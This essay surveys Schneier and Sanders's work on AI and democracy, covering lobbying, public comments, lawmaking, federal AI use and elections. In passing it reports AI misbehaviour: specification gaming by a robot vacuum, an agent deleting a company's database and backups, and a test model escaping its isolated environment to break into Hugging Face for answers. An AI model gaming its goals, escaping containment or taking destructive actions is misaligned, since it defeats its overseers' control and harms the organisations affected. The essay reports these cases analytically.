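# Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on AI and democracy: the essays, Rewiring Democracy and the case for public AI

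## The authors, their essays and the argument of Rewiring Democracy

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, and Nathan E. Sanders, a data scientist, have written together since January 2023 about how artificial intelligence affects democratic government. Their dozens of joint essays cover lobbying, public comment on regulations, lawmaking, elections, and the work of agencies and courts. They bring their argument together in *Rewiring Democracy*, a book MIT Press published in October 2025. Their main proposal is public AI, meaning models that public institutions would develop and run under democratic control and offer alongside those of companies such as OpenAI and Google.

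Schneier came to the subject from cryptography and computer security, has written more than a dozen books and has testified before Congress. He teaches public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Toronto. Sanders has a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics and helped lead data science teams at WarnerMedia and Legendary Pictures. According to *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of the book, Sanders has also built software that lets citizens help oversee environmental regulation.

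Sanders and Schneier usually publish their joint essays first in a newspaper or magazine. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), for example, appeared in The Guardian on 15 June 2026. Two days later Schneier reposted the text on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *AI Use by the US Government* (2026). He also collects his posts and essays in Crypto-Gram, a free monthly newsletter, so the same argument can appear under two titles and several dates. The Guardian is the pair's usual outlet, and Schneier's list, *Essays* (2026), shows seven joint pieces there between June and September 2026. They also write a series in The Renovator that returns to cases from the book.

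### From tax loopholes to political power

Schneier set out the root idea before ChatGPT was released, in *The Coming AI Hackers*, a report that Harvard's Belfer Center published in April 2021. The report extended hacking from computers to any system of rules. A hack, in this sense, is something that a system permits but its designers did not intend. In AI hacking, an AI system finds and uses strategies that follow the rules but defeat their purpose.

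Tax is Schneier's standard example. A tax code is a set of rules that turns inputs, such as a company's income and legal form, into an output, the tax it owes. Accountants and lawyers search the code for combinations that the legislature never foresaw. In computer security terms, a loophole is a vulnerability and the avoidance strategy that uses it is an exploit. Schneier saw no reason why developers could not train an AI on the world's tax laws, government opinions and court rulings to search for loopholes, and then do the same with the rules of financial markets, legislatures and elections. Such a system would search faster and on a larger scale than any accounting firm could.

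Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reported two ways an AI could come to hack a system. Someone might tell it to look for profitable loopholes, or it might hack the system by accident because its designer specified a goal slightly different from the intended one. Schneier gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose programmer wanted it to avoid objects and told it not to trigger its bumper sensors. The robot found a way to avoid triggering the sensors without avoiding the objects. Computer scientists call this specification gaming, and Schneier worried about it more than about deliberate misuse.

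In *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), Schneier argued that most hacking is done by the rich and powerful, who can pay for the best advisers and often get their hacks accepted as normal. In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) extend that concern to AI. They treat democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions, and they credit AI with four advantages over people in handling information: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Whoever directs the AI gains these advantages. In an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders stated the thesis that AI is a "power magnifying technology", which both the powerful and the relatively powerless can use, though the powerful start with more power to magnify. Some of Sanders's colleagues in Massachusetts are experimenting with AI that helps groups agree on policy proposals,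 while the ruler of Dubai has promised to use AI for a comprehensive legislative plan. Ordinary citizens can take part in the first kind of project, but even a better chatbot would not enable them to attempt the second.

Schneier and Sanders therefore judge any use of AI by whether it spreads power among many people or concentrates it in a few. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), their summary of the book, they explain how AI can concentrate power. A newly elected leader has to act through a civil service with many layers and struggles to impose a policy on all of them. Once an AI model does part of that work, the leader can change what happens everywhere the model is used by changing its instructions. Ohio has spent five years using AI to revise its administrative code, and the project's leaders describe the work as improving efficiency by deleting millions of redundant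 words. A government with other aims could use the same software to remove every clause that protects a particular class of people.

Their examples of spreading power are smaller. The Worker's Lab, an American nonprofit, is developing apps that let service workers report safety violations. In their 2023 strike, Hollywood's writers won protection against displacement by AI and the right to use it themselves. Schneier and Sanders also observe that people adopt AI first where they don't need permission. For example, a US federal judge needed no one's permission to begin using it in 2024 to help interpret the plain meaning of words in law.

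Schneier and Sanders propose a programme with four parts, which they call the four Rs. The first is to reform the economics of AI through more transparency, limits on the exploitative use of data, public oversight and a public option that competes with corporate models. The second is to resist harmful uses; their usual example is face recognition in policing. The third is for governments to use AI responsibly where it improves their services. The fourth is to renovate democratic institutions whose rules were not designed for AI, such as the rules on political advertising. Schneier told Jacobsen that this last task feels the most urgent, and conceded that most of the changes it requires are not specific to AI. This is a large concession because it makes the programme depend on reforms that American politics has failed to deliver for reasons unrelated to software.

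### The test at work: 3,611 federal uses

On 14 April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the US government, 70% more than in the Biden administration's last list. Sanders and Schneier read through the inventory for their June essay, and their verdicts are milder than the essay's headline.

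An office of the Department of Health and Human Services hired the data company Palantir to scan all grant applications and flag those out of line with the administration's ideology. Schneier and Sanders find this sinister at first sight but partly excuse it, because agencies are supposed to follow executive orders and an opponent's real quarrel is therefore with the policy. This looks too generous by their own test. A leader who can have every application checked against a political line, at little cost and without relying on the cooperation of hundreds of officials, has the kind of control they warn about in the book. The policy may be worse than the software, but the software lets the administration carry it out more completely.

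The Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess the "potential for misconduct" of newly admitted inmates. It would send some people into high-security confinement before they have done anything wrong in custody. The authors point out that prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades, and that such systems are often biased and ineffective.

They defend using AI for translation. Customs and Border Protection has given its officers an AI translator for times when no human interpreter is available. The authors acknowledge that an interpreter understands nuance and physical cues better, but argue that an officer with a competent machine is better off than one who cannot communicate at all. The inventory lists 70 translation uses, up about a fifth from 58 in 2024. The whole list grew by 70%, so the kind of use they find easiest to justify is a shrinking share of the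 total.

Their main complaint is that the government discloses so little. Most descriptions are one sentence long and few exceed a paragraph, so a reader cannot tell a careful project from a reckless one. Agencies must consult the public only on uses they label "high impact", and they apply the label inconsistently. The alarming cases that the authors single out include the prison system, suicide-risk assessment on the veterans' crisis line and the control of nuclear reactors. Only the prison system comes with any plan to involve the public.

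Sanders and Schneier look to France and Canada for a better model. The French Digital Republic Act of 2016 covers every algorithm that automates an administrative decision. The people affected must be told that an algorithm was involved, they can appeal to a human reviewer, and anyone can request the algorithm as a public record. Canada launched a registry of AI uses in 2025 that resembles the American one, but it also has an older federal directive with more force. The directive requires agencies that want to automate decisions about citizens to score the risks, explain the risks and benefits in detail, and consult certain stakeholders from the start. Sanders and Schneier would add a public comment period and a duty to answer the comments, and they want American federal and state governments to adopt both the assessments and the comment process. These measures would give applicants and courts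 information to examine, though they would not stop an administration from screening grants for ideology.

### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers agree that the book ranges widely. Bloomberg's reviewer, quoted by the publisher Penguin Random House, found "a dizzying list" of uses for AI and of ways each could go wrong. The Irish Times's reviewer called the authors' excitement infectious and took seriously the hope that AI could wean lawmakers off lobbyists. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Rewiring Democracy* (2026), a short notice for Christianity Today, Harvest Prude found the book thought-provoking but was not convinced that AI would make government more responsive. Prude also wanted more discussion of whether a machine should do certain jobs, as well as whether it can.

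The sharpest criticism is of the idea that democracy is an information system. In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review for Nature, Eubanks (2025) objects that people form their preferences in the course of governing themselves, not beforehand, and that street-level officials make policy as often as they carry it out. An AI proxy that votes on a citizen's behalf, an idea the book explores, would skip the arguments that might have changed that citizen's mind. Eubanks adds that this view of democracy rests on the assumption that disagreements will dissolve once everyone has good data. That seems unfair to Schneier and Sanders, who write that people will like or despise an automated policy depending on whether they side with those in power. The point about how preferences form is harder to answer, because the four advantages they claim for AI all concern processing preferences that already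 exist.

Diab (2026), in a review of *Rewiring Democracy*, makes a related argument from law. Diab argues that legislators often leave a clause vague on purpose so that they can agree on a bill, and that software that drafts clearer statutes may remove the vagueness that let the bill pass. Diab finds the chapter on agencies more plausible because it compares AI with existing bureaucracies, which are opaque and error-prone, rather than with an ideal one. Diab is doubtful about the book's argument on courts. Schneier and Sanders argue that human judges are opaque too, and that litigants mainly need cogent and consistent reasons. Their safeguards are disclosure of the AI's role, consent and human review. Diab replies that people accept a verdict partly because a human reached it through moral and social judgement, and that the safeguards may not replace this.

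Another complaint, made in the review *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, is that Schneier and Sanders catalogue products without evaluating how well they perform. The reviewer also finds their remedies underdeveloped, asking what it means for an AI to be "actively debiased" or for a company to be transparent about a system its own engineers cannot explain. The first criticism matters for everything else the pair have written, because a list of deployments shows that people are trying AI in government but not that the results are better.

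### Is AI a tool?

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) divide AI's faults into technological problems and problems of incentives under capitalism, a distinction on which most of their work rests. The technological problems include mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks, and developers have made progress on these. The capitalism problems concern who pays for the electricity, who shares in the gains and whether publishers lose their content and revenue. Some faults, such as flattering users and answering with unearned confidence, belong to both groups. Schneier and Sanders blame these on companies that choose to train models to give pleasing answers.

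Schneier and Sanders give the example of an AI assistant for a doctor. It could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens. Schneier repeats the point in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (November 2026), writing that how far AI supports or diminishes human agency depends "mostly on the economic system in which it is embedded". Schneier and Sanders therefore conclude that a pause in AI research, a moratorium on data centres or federal screening of the most advanced models would miss the larger social problem. They would rather make companies pay for the energy and environmental costs of AI, tax their profits adequately and enforce antitrust law.

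The doctor example depends on the assistant doing what its owner wants in both versions, but Schneier's other essays from the same summer are about AI that acts against its owner's wishes. Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan compared AI agents to the genies of folklore, a comparison Schneier had already made in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021). The 2026 essays describe an agent that deleted a company's database and all its backups while trying to get past a snag in a routine task. In July 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test in an isolated environment got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers.

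A defender of the tool premise can say that OpenAI had chosen to switch off the safety filters for the test, and that a company under less commercial pressure might have been more careful. That explains some of the risk, but not why the model sought the answers in a way its controllers never intended. A public laboratory that ran the same test on a similar model would have to worry about the same thing, and no shareholders were involved when the robot vacuum of 2021 misbehaved. The premise therefore helps explain who gains from AI, but it is a poor general account of where the danger comes from. This also weakens the case against screening advanced models, since a check before release is one way to catch behaviour that nobody ordered.

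### How fast will it happen?

The other premise, which Schneier and Sanders state briefly in the August essay, is that the integration of AI into people's lives, businesses and governments will take "years if not decades". The book also expects gradual change; *Review of Rewiring Democracy* quotes them as not expecting AI to replace civil servants "anytime soon". The reviewer in *Rewiring Democracy (But Not Too Much)* (2025) thought this too calm, objecting that many of the book's examples predate large language models and that it says too little about what happens when huge numbers of autonomous agents enter public life at once.

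Forecasters have since moved their dates closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". On 10 November 2026, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029.

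The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%, and they have not settled why their model was wrong. The new forecast depends heavily on one estimate for one company, so it could change again, and the group has promised to revise it in either direction. Even so, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought the group's dates forward by more than a year.

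The forecasters predict when a capability will arrive, whereas Schneier and Sanders are talking about its absorption into society, so both could be right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for both views. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by human and organisational change. Even if drug discovery gets faster, for instance, clinical trials will still take years. They also doubt that success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work, and report that they had leading AI agents produce research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. Unlike people who cite such bottlenecks as a reason for calm, Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform and a more resilient society, which brings them close to the fourth part of Schneier and Sanders's programme.

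The premise that change will be slow is therefore defensible for changes that need a new law, a budget or the consent of a profession. It is weaker for government work that officials can hand to a machine on their own authority. The best evidence of this comes from Schneier and Sanders themselves. The federal judge they describe needed nobody's approval, and the federal inventory grew by 70% from one administration's list to the next. But nearly all their remedies will be slow to arrive, because impact assessments, comment periods and rights of appeal require legislators or agency heads to act. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about 2027, agencies will be choosing among far more capable systems before most of those rules exist.

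## Lobbying, public comments and the writing of laws

The first joint essay by Schneier and Sanders to reach a wide audience, *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, was about lobbying. The New York Times published it in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They worried most about a system that could both generate text and work out whom to persuade, which would be a form of AI hacking aimed at legislatures. Mass-produced text alone worried them less, because bots had flooded public consultations before and platforms had become better at removing fake accounts.

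Schneier and Sanders imagined a model of political networks (the links between legislators, committees, donors and interest groups) that would find the member of Congress with the most leverage over a subject such as corporate taxation. It could start with undecided members of the committee that controls a bill, then move to the majority party as a floor vote approached. It might pick out members with influence over the leadership but a low public profile, since few lobbyists compete for their attention. It might then identify the group that most influences such a member and estimate how large a donation would win that group over.

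A language model would write the letters, comments and advertisements. Schneier and Sanders thought these would achieve little unless they reached the right people, and that a list of targets would be of little use without persuasive messages to send. Human lobbying firms tend to stay within one state because law and procedure differ so much between states. With both parts working together, an AI-assisted firm might try to insert text into every bill moving through Congress or all the state legislatures.

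Schneier and Sanders concluded that the same software would probably make the already powerful more powerful. They acknowledged that it could give people who cannot afford a lobbyist some of a lobbyist's skill, but they did not expect this to be the main effect, because lobbying also takes money and insiders with access to legislators, and AI supplies neither.

### Amendments that nobody notices

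Two months later, in the MIT Technology Review essay *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, they suggested that such a system might produce microlegislation, political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests. McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, and the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some amendments came directly from lobbyists' comments, and an amendment was more likely to pass when the groups behind it had given money to senators on the committee.

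The system Schneier and Sanders describe has three components. The first is a language model that drafts small changes to bills, trained on past amendments and the bills they belonged to. Because language models can also summarise documents, the system could predict whether a human reader would notice what a change does. The second component estimates how much money each change would make for the client, which serves as a score for training the drafting model. Schneier and Sanders considered this the hardest part, since software would have to turn legal prose into figures that an economic model can use. The third component treats legislators and lobbyists as points in a network and learns from past cases how a message or a contribution alters votes. The system would generate millions of amendments, keep the most profitable few and produce a plan for passing them.

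McKay's results are evidence that computers can predict what happens to an amendment, but weaker evidence that they can learn how to change the outcome. Groups may give money to senators who already agree with them, so a model trained on such records could forecast votes well and still be a poor guide to where to spend more money.

### Old remedies for a new lobbyist

In *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (February 2023), Schneier and Sanders rejected several obvious defences, including detecting AI-written text. They thought detection would fail because classifiers were imprecise and text generators were improving faster, and that it would shut out constituents who use AI to put their thoughts into words or translate them. They argued that if a message matches what a real person means, it should not matter whether a machine or a human assistant helped to write it.

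Schneier and Sanders saw some value in identity checks and slower procedures, but objected that these measures protect the status quo and do nothing to weaken those who already have power. They also opposed withholding the public records that a lobbying AI would train on, because citizens need those records too.

Their preferred remedies predate ChatGPT. Limits on campaign contributions would make politicians less dependent on a few large donors. Wider disclosure would reveal who pays for advocacy, and organisations that benefit from AI impersonation of constituents would face heavier penalties. Their most important recommendation is to make it easier for people to take part, for instance through paid leave to testify and childcare at public meetings.

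The March essay added that Congress should rely less on enormous must-pass bills, and that lobbyists should publish, within days of a meeting, a summary of what they asked for. It also called for more time between an amendment and the vote, which is hard to reconcile with Schneier and Sanders's dislike of slower procedure a month earlier. The delay makes sense for microlegislation, because a hidden clause works only if nobody reads it in time. But it suggests that some slowness does reduce the advantage of the powerful.

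### Letters and comments

People were faking public comments on a mass scale before language models existed, so any claim that AI has made the problem worse has to be measured against that earlier fraud. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for views on net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should treat all internet traffic alike. Schneier and Sanders recount in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026) that broadband providers orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake.

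AI changes the quality of each message. In *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023), the political scientists Kreps and Kriner explain that politicians have good reason to listen to people who care enough to write, because most voters know little about any given policy. In 2020 they tested whether a machine could pass for such people by sending about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 state legislators, choosing at random between letters written by humans and letters written by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. On three issues, legislators replied to the two kinds of letter at statistically indistinguishable rates. On the other three, they replied to the AI letters less often, but only by about two percentage points on average. A reply suggests that the office took the sender for a constituent, but it does not mean that the letter changed anyone's mind.

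The evidence on how much AI-written text reaches government is weaker than it appears. In their February 2026 essay, Schneier and Sanders cited a 2025 estimate that a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau involved AI. The figure almost certainly comes from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examined consumer complaints about disputes with banks or lenders, not comments on proposed rules. Its method flagged 1.5% of the complaint text as AI-written before ChatGPT's release, 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

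The figure is therefore not evidence of AI lobbying. It better fits Schneier and Sanders's hope about access. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI use in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in those with more (17.4%), which is unusual for a new technology. But use was still much higher in highly urbanised areas than elsewhere, and the researchers did not establish whether AI helped anyone to win a complaint.

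The best-documented recent campaign concerned air pollution in Southern California. The South Coast Air Quality Management District proposed fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters, and estimated that its rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The district usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. The district's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five in June 2025.

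A Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026), established less than that title suggests. The air district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders and received five replies. Two people confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about them. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were sent without the named sender's knowledge, but three denials are a serious warning. CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions, so what its AI did is unclear. People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but the board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue.

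CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) reports that advocates have asked state and local prosecutors to investigate, and that CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas projects in North Carolina. The consultant who took credit for the California campaign did not tell the newspaper who had paid for it, and the disclosure rules that Schneier and Sanders favour could have required an answer. But the district's staff learned of the three denials through a kind of identity check, which they made because the flood of emails looked suspicious. Contacting a random sample of senders afterwards would burden few people, and it seems easier to defend than making every commenter prove who they are.

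AI's role is much clearer in a case from August 2026. The group Neighbors for Strong Communities wanted California's attorney general to settle a lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, and its website offered to turn visitors' thoughts into personal messages. Antell (2026), in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, describes typing a 14-word note of thanks for trying to block the merger, which the software rewrote as a plea to stop opposing the deal.

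Reversing a message's position takes no technical skill. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* reports that ChatGPT wrote a plausible objection to a Department of Labor proposal and, when asked, quickly turned it into a statement of support. An AI detector would treat Antell's altered message the same as an honest letter written with a chatbot's help. In 2023, Schneier and Sanders proposed testing whether the words match the person's intent. That test distinguishes the two messages, but an official can apply it only by asking the sender.

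### When numbers matter

Comment counts can also mislead without AI. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the federal comment site, could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* how they raised one count from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule for federal grants when the true number was just over 164,000.

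Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both answered public comments in government jobs, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law on rulemaking does not require federal agencies to consider the volume of comments. It focuses more on the substance of each distinct argument. Even good arguments often change little. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that the binding text stayed the same in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment.

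Flooding therefore looks most dangerous at bodies like the South Coast board, where members vote, margins are narrow and 20,000 emails come as a shock. In federal rulemaking, a campaign would gain more from a few hundred distinct, well-informed objections than from a million copies of one letter. Language models have also made that kind of campaign cheaper to run.

### AI reading what AI wrote

Schneier and Sanders describe an arms race in which opponents keep adopting the same technology to gain an edge over each other. Agencies could once set aside general comments and concentrate on specific ones, which most citizens had no time to write. Now that AI supplies the detail, officials receive more and longer comments that they cannot easily dismiss, so they turn to AI to sort, summarise and answer them. Schneier and Sanders expect any advantage to be temporary, while the companies that sell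 the AI profit whichever side is ahead.

*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) compares government with Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from chatbots. The magazine later reopened with what its editors consider an adequate way of telling human and AI stories apart. A government agency has less freedom to refuse submissions. Schneier and Sanders want agencies to use AI defensively, though they accept that this will never fully succeed. As in their other work, they judge uses of AI by who gains power, since the software that helps a citizen describe an experience to a legislator also lets a company fake public support.

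There is good evidence that reading messages from the public is getting harder. About half the emails to one British MP's office now involve AI, according to a Guardian report that EconoTimes relayed in *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). Agencies and researchers have usually recognised mass campaigns by their repeated wording. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating AI-assisted policy feedback in US rulemaking, acknowledges that AI rewrites defeat MinHash, a standard technique for finding near-identical texts. It leaves detecting such rewrites as an open problem.

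Government is also starting to use AI to write the rules that people comment on. The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, according to an *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). People could soon use one model to draft a rule, another to write an objection to it and a third to summarise the objection for an official who has read neither text.

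Schneier and Sanders worry that officials will use AI to dismiss the public more efficiently. Officials could also overlook useful comments unintentionally. Marcum and Paine point out that the few comments with information that would improve a rule can get lost in a huge docket. An AI summary that accurately reports what most people wrote could leave those comments out.

### AI in the legislature

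Lawmakers began using chatbots without any change in procedure. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed the first known AI-written law without knowing that AI had written it. Ramiro Rosário, the councilman who proposed it, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written all of it, as The Peak reported in *ChatGPT made a law in Brazil*. He said he had kept this secret to provoke a debate. In Massachusetts, state senator Barry Finegold had openly used ChatGPT to help draft a bill on regulating AI.

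In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), Schneier and Sanders predict that AI will shift power from the executive to the legislature. They cite research on bills enacted between 1993 and 2014, which found that significant laws were 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. A Congress that distrusts the president wants to leave agencies little discretion. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write detailed laws by overturning the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies wide latitude in interpreting statutes. Congress now has to settle more details itself or delegate them explicitly, and AI would let a small staff draft at that level of detail. Schneier and Sanders also warn of a shift in the opposite direction if a leader uses AI to control agencies.

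Researchers who compared state bills found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. Part-time legislators with no staff take free drafting help where they can get it, and chatbots are another source. AI could make loopholes easier to write, as Schneier and Sanders forecast, but it could also weaken one of lobbyists' oldest means of influence, which is supplying draft bills.

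So far legislatures have mostly used AI for more modest tasks. The US House clerk's office began using it in 2024 to work out how new bills relate to existing law. France's executive branch trained a model called LLaMandement to write neutral summaries of the amendments that members of parliament propose, so that officials can prepare the government's response. The model does not draft amendments. In a survey of US state legislative staff, 20% reported using AI, but that could mean anything from editing an email to drafting a clause.

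The most ambitious example is in the US Virgin Islands, which Schneier and Sanders describe in their September 2026 essay *How AI Is Helping to Write a New Constitution in the US Virgin Islands*. The territory has been trying to adopt a constitution since 1964. Congress rejected an earlier draft because it gave special rights to particular groups, as *Constituting self-determination* (2026) recounts. A sixth convention finished revising its draft on 30 January 2026, according to the St. Croix Source, and the islands expect to hold a referendum in 2027.

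The convention's constitutional adviser, Richard Albert, told delegates to tighten the draft's language on rights. VI Consortium's *V.I. Constitution Draft Called Historic but Legally Risky* reports that Albert warned of federal objections, internal contradictions and court rulings the delegates had not intended. AI should help with the contradictions, and Schneier and Sanders had already recommended it for finding inconsistencies in long bills. It can't decide what the delegates mean or make Congress accept a draft, and Congress's objection defeated the earlier attempt.

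### Automated targeting

Nobody appears to have demonstrated the automated targeting of legislators, the most distinctive part of the 2023 forecast. Nay (2023) published an early demonstration with open code, in which a language model judged whether bills in Congress mattered to a given company and drafted letters to their sponsors. The model did not have to search for the person with the most leverage, since a sponsor's name is printed on the bill.

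CiviClick's campaign doesn't provide the missing evidence either. Its chief executive said it was gruelling to contact more than half a million people from a database and ask them to write to the board. The company selected which citizens to contact, but it asked all of them to write to the same board members. The allegations in North Carolina modestly support the prediction that one firm could run such campaigns in several states. There is no documented case of microlegislation in which an AI designed a hidden amendment and steered it into law.

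This is hard to interpret because Schneier and Sanders predicted that such systems would be difficult to detect, especially when they advise a human lobbyist. A firm that owned one would have little reason to advertise it. The disclosure rules they propose would reveal who paid a lobbyist and what the lobbyist asked for, but not whether software had chosen which legislator to lobby.

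## Election campaigns and the milestones set in 2023

Schneier and Sanders published their main election forecasts in 2023, early enough to check them against two American elections. That April, the Republican National Committee released an advertisement that used AI imagery to show a grim second term for Joe Biden. In *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot*, published in The Atlantic, Sanders and Schneier (2023) were confident that the 2024 presidential campaign would bring personalised fundraising emails written by AI and text messages from chatbots urging people to vote. They thought it might also bring some deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video of a real person) in the form of candidates' avatars.

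Sanders and Schneier were more interested in conversation than in images. A canvasser might knock on 50 doors in two hours to find one voter willing to talk, whereas OpenAI charged pennies to process about 800 words. A chatbot trained on a candidate's views could answer questions, test messages and collect opinions from anyone with a phone. It might help people think through their own politics or just tell them what they wanted to hear. Sanders and Schneier therefore wanted campaigns to disclose when a voter was talking to a machine, and proposed a public, anonymised log of the conversations to expose candidates who changed their positions from voter to voter.

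### What happened in 2024

Schneier and Sanders looked back in *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* (2024) and found examples of most of what they had forecast. Companies such as Quiller were selling AI that drafts fundraising emails. Asa Hutchinson, Dean Phillips and Francis Suarez had each released a chatbot version of himself while running for president. Jason Palmer, a fringe candidate who used AI to produce emails, texts, audio and video, beat Biden in American Samoa, where fewer than a hundred people voted.

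These were fairly safe predictions, since campaigns were already trying out the technology in early 2023. The Atlantic essay made a bolder claim, that generative AI would change how candidates reach voters as much as railways and television had. Nothing in the 2024 record shows a change close to that size. None of the three candidates with chatbots won a primary. Translation impressed Schneier and Sanders most, and politicians from Narendra Modi to the mayor of New York used it to reach people who speak other languages.

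Deepfake audio about election rigging spread in Slovakia days before its 2023 election, and a robocall in a fake Biden voice later told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. According to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), Schneier said afterwards that such incidents did not seem to have decided any election he and Sanders knew of.

Independent observers agreed. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, blamed the dire predictions on political people who did not understand the technology and technologists who did not understand campaigns. Its article *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?* added that campaigns could already do most of what AI offered. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found no intent to deceive in about half its cases and concluded that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

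This is good evidence that deepfakes were not widespread, but weaker evidence that none had an effect. Schneier and Sanders wrote in 2023 that elections are too complex for anyone to trace a surprising result to one use of AI. If so, nobody can easily rule out that a fake affected a close race either.

Experiments published in 2025 further support the idea that conversation persuades. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Preferences moved further than they usually do after a video advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it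 less accurate. But participants in both studies had agreed to talk. A campaign has to get distracted voters to start the conversation, a problem Sanders and Schneier hoped chatbots would solve.

Voters seem willing to start conversations themselves. AP-NORC, a polling centre, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Much of that use presumably involves general assistants such as ChatGPT. If so, the companies that train the models have more influence over these conversations than any candidate does, which the 2023 essay did not anticipate.

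### The six milestones

A few months after the Atlantic essay, Schneier and Sanders proposed six milestones for judging when AI was having a real effect on politics. In *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics*, written for MIT Technology Review, they looked for events that would matter, could plausibly happen soon and would be recognisable when they happened. They rejected "AI swings an election" because nobody could observe it, and "voters elect an AI" because it was too far off. The table scores the six milestones. "Not shown" means that there is not enough public evidence to tell whether a milestone has been met.

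| Milestone | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A legislature or agency accepts testimony or a comment that an AI generated, submitted under the AI's name | Partly met | AI-written text reaches governments regularly, but the well-known cases carried human names |
| Adoption of the first novel legislative amendment to a bill written by AI | Partly met | Porto Alegre passed a whole law written by ChatGPT, but there is no documented case of an AI-designed amendment |
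| AI-generated political messaging outscores campaign consultant recommendations in poll testing | Partly met | Research suggests that AI roughly equals human writers, which falls short of beating consultants |
| AI creates a political party with its own platform and attracts human candidates who win elections | Not met | Denmark's Synthetic Party missed the ballot in 2022; Japan's Team Mirai wins seats, but people founded it |
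| AI autonomously generates profit and makes political campaign contributions | Not shown | Donation records would not reveal an AI behind a human or corporate donor |
| AI achieves a coordinated policy outcome across multiple jurisdictions | Not shown | CiviClick faces allegations in two states, but people ran its campaigns and its AI's role is unclear |

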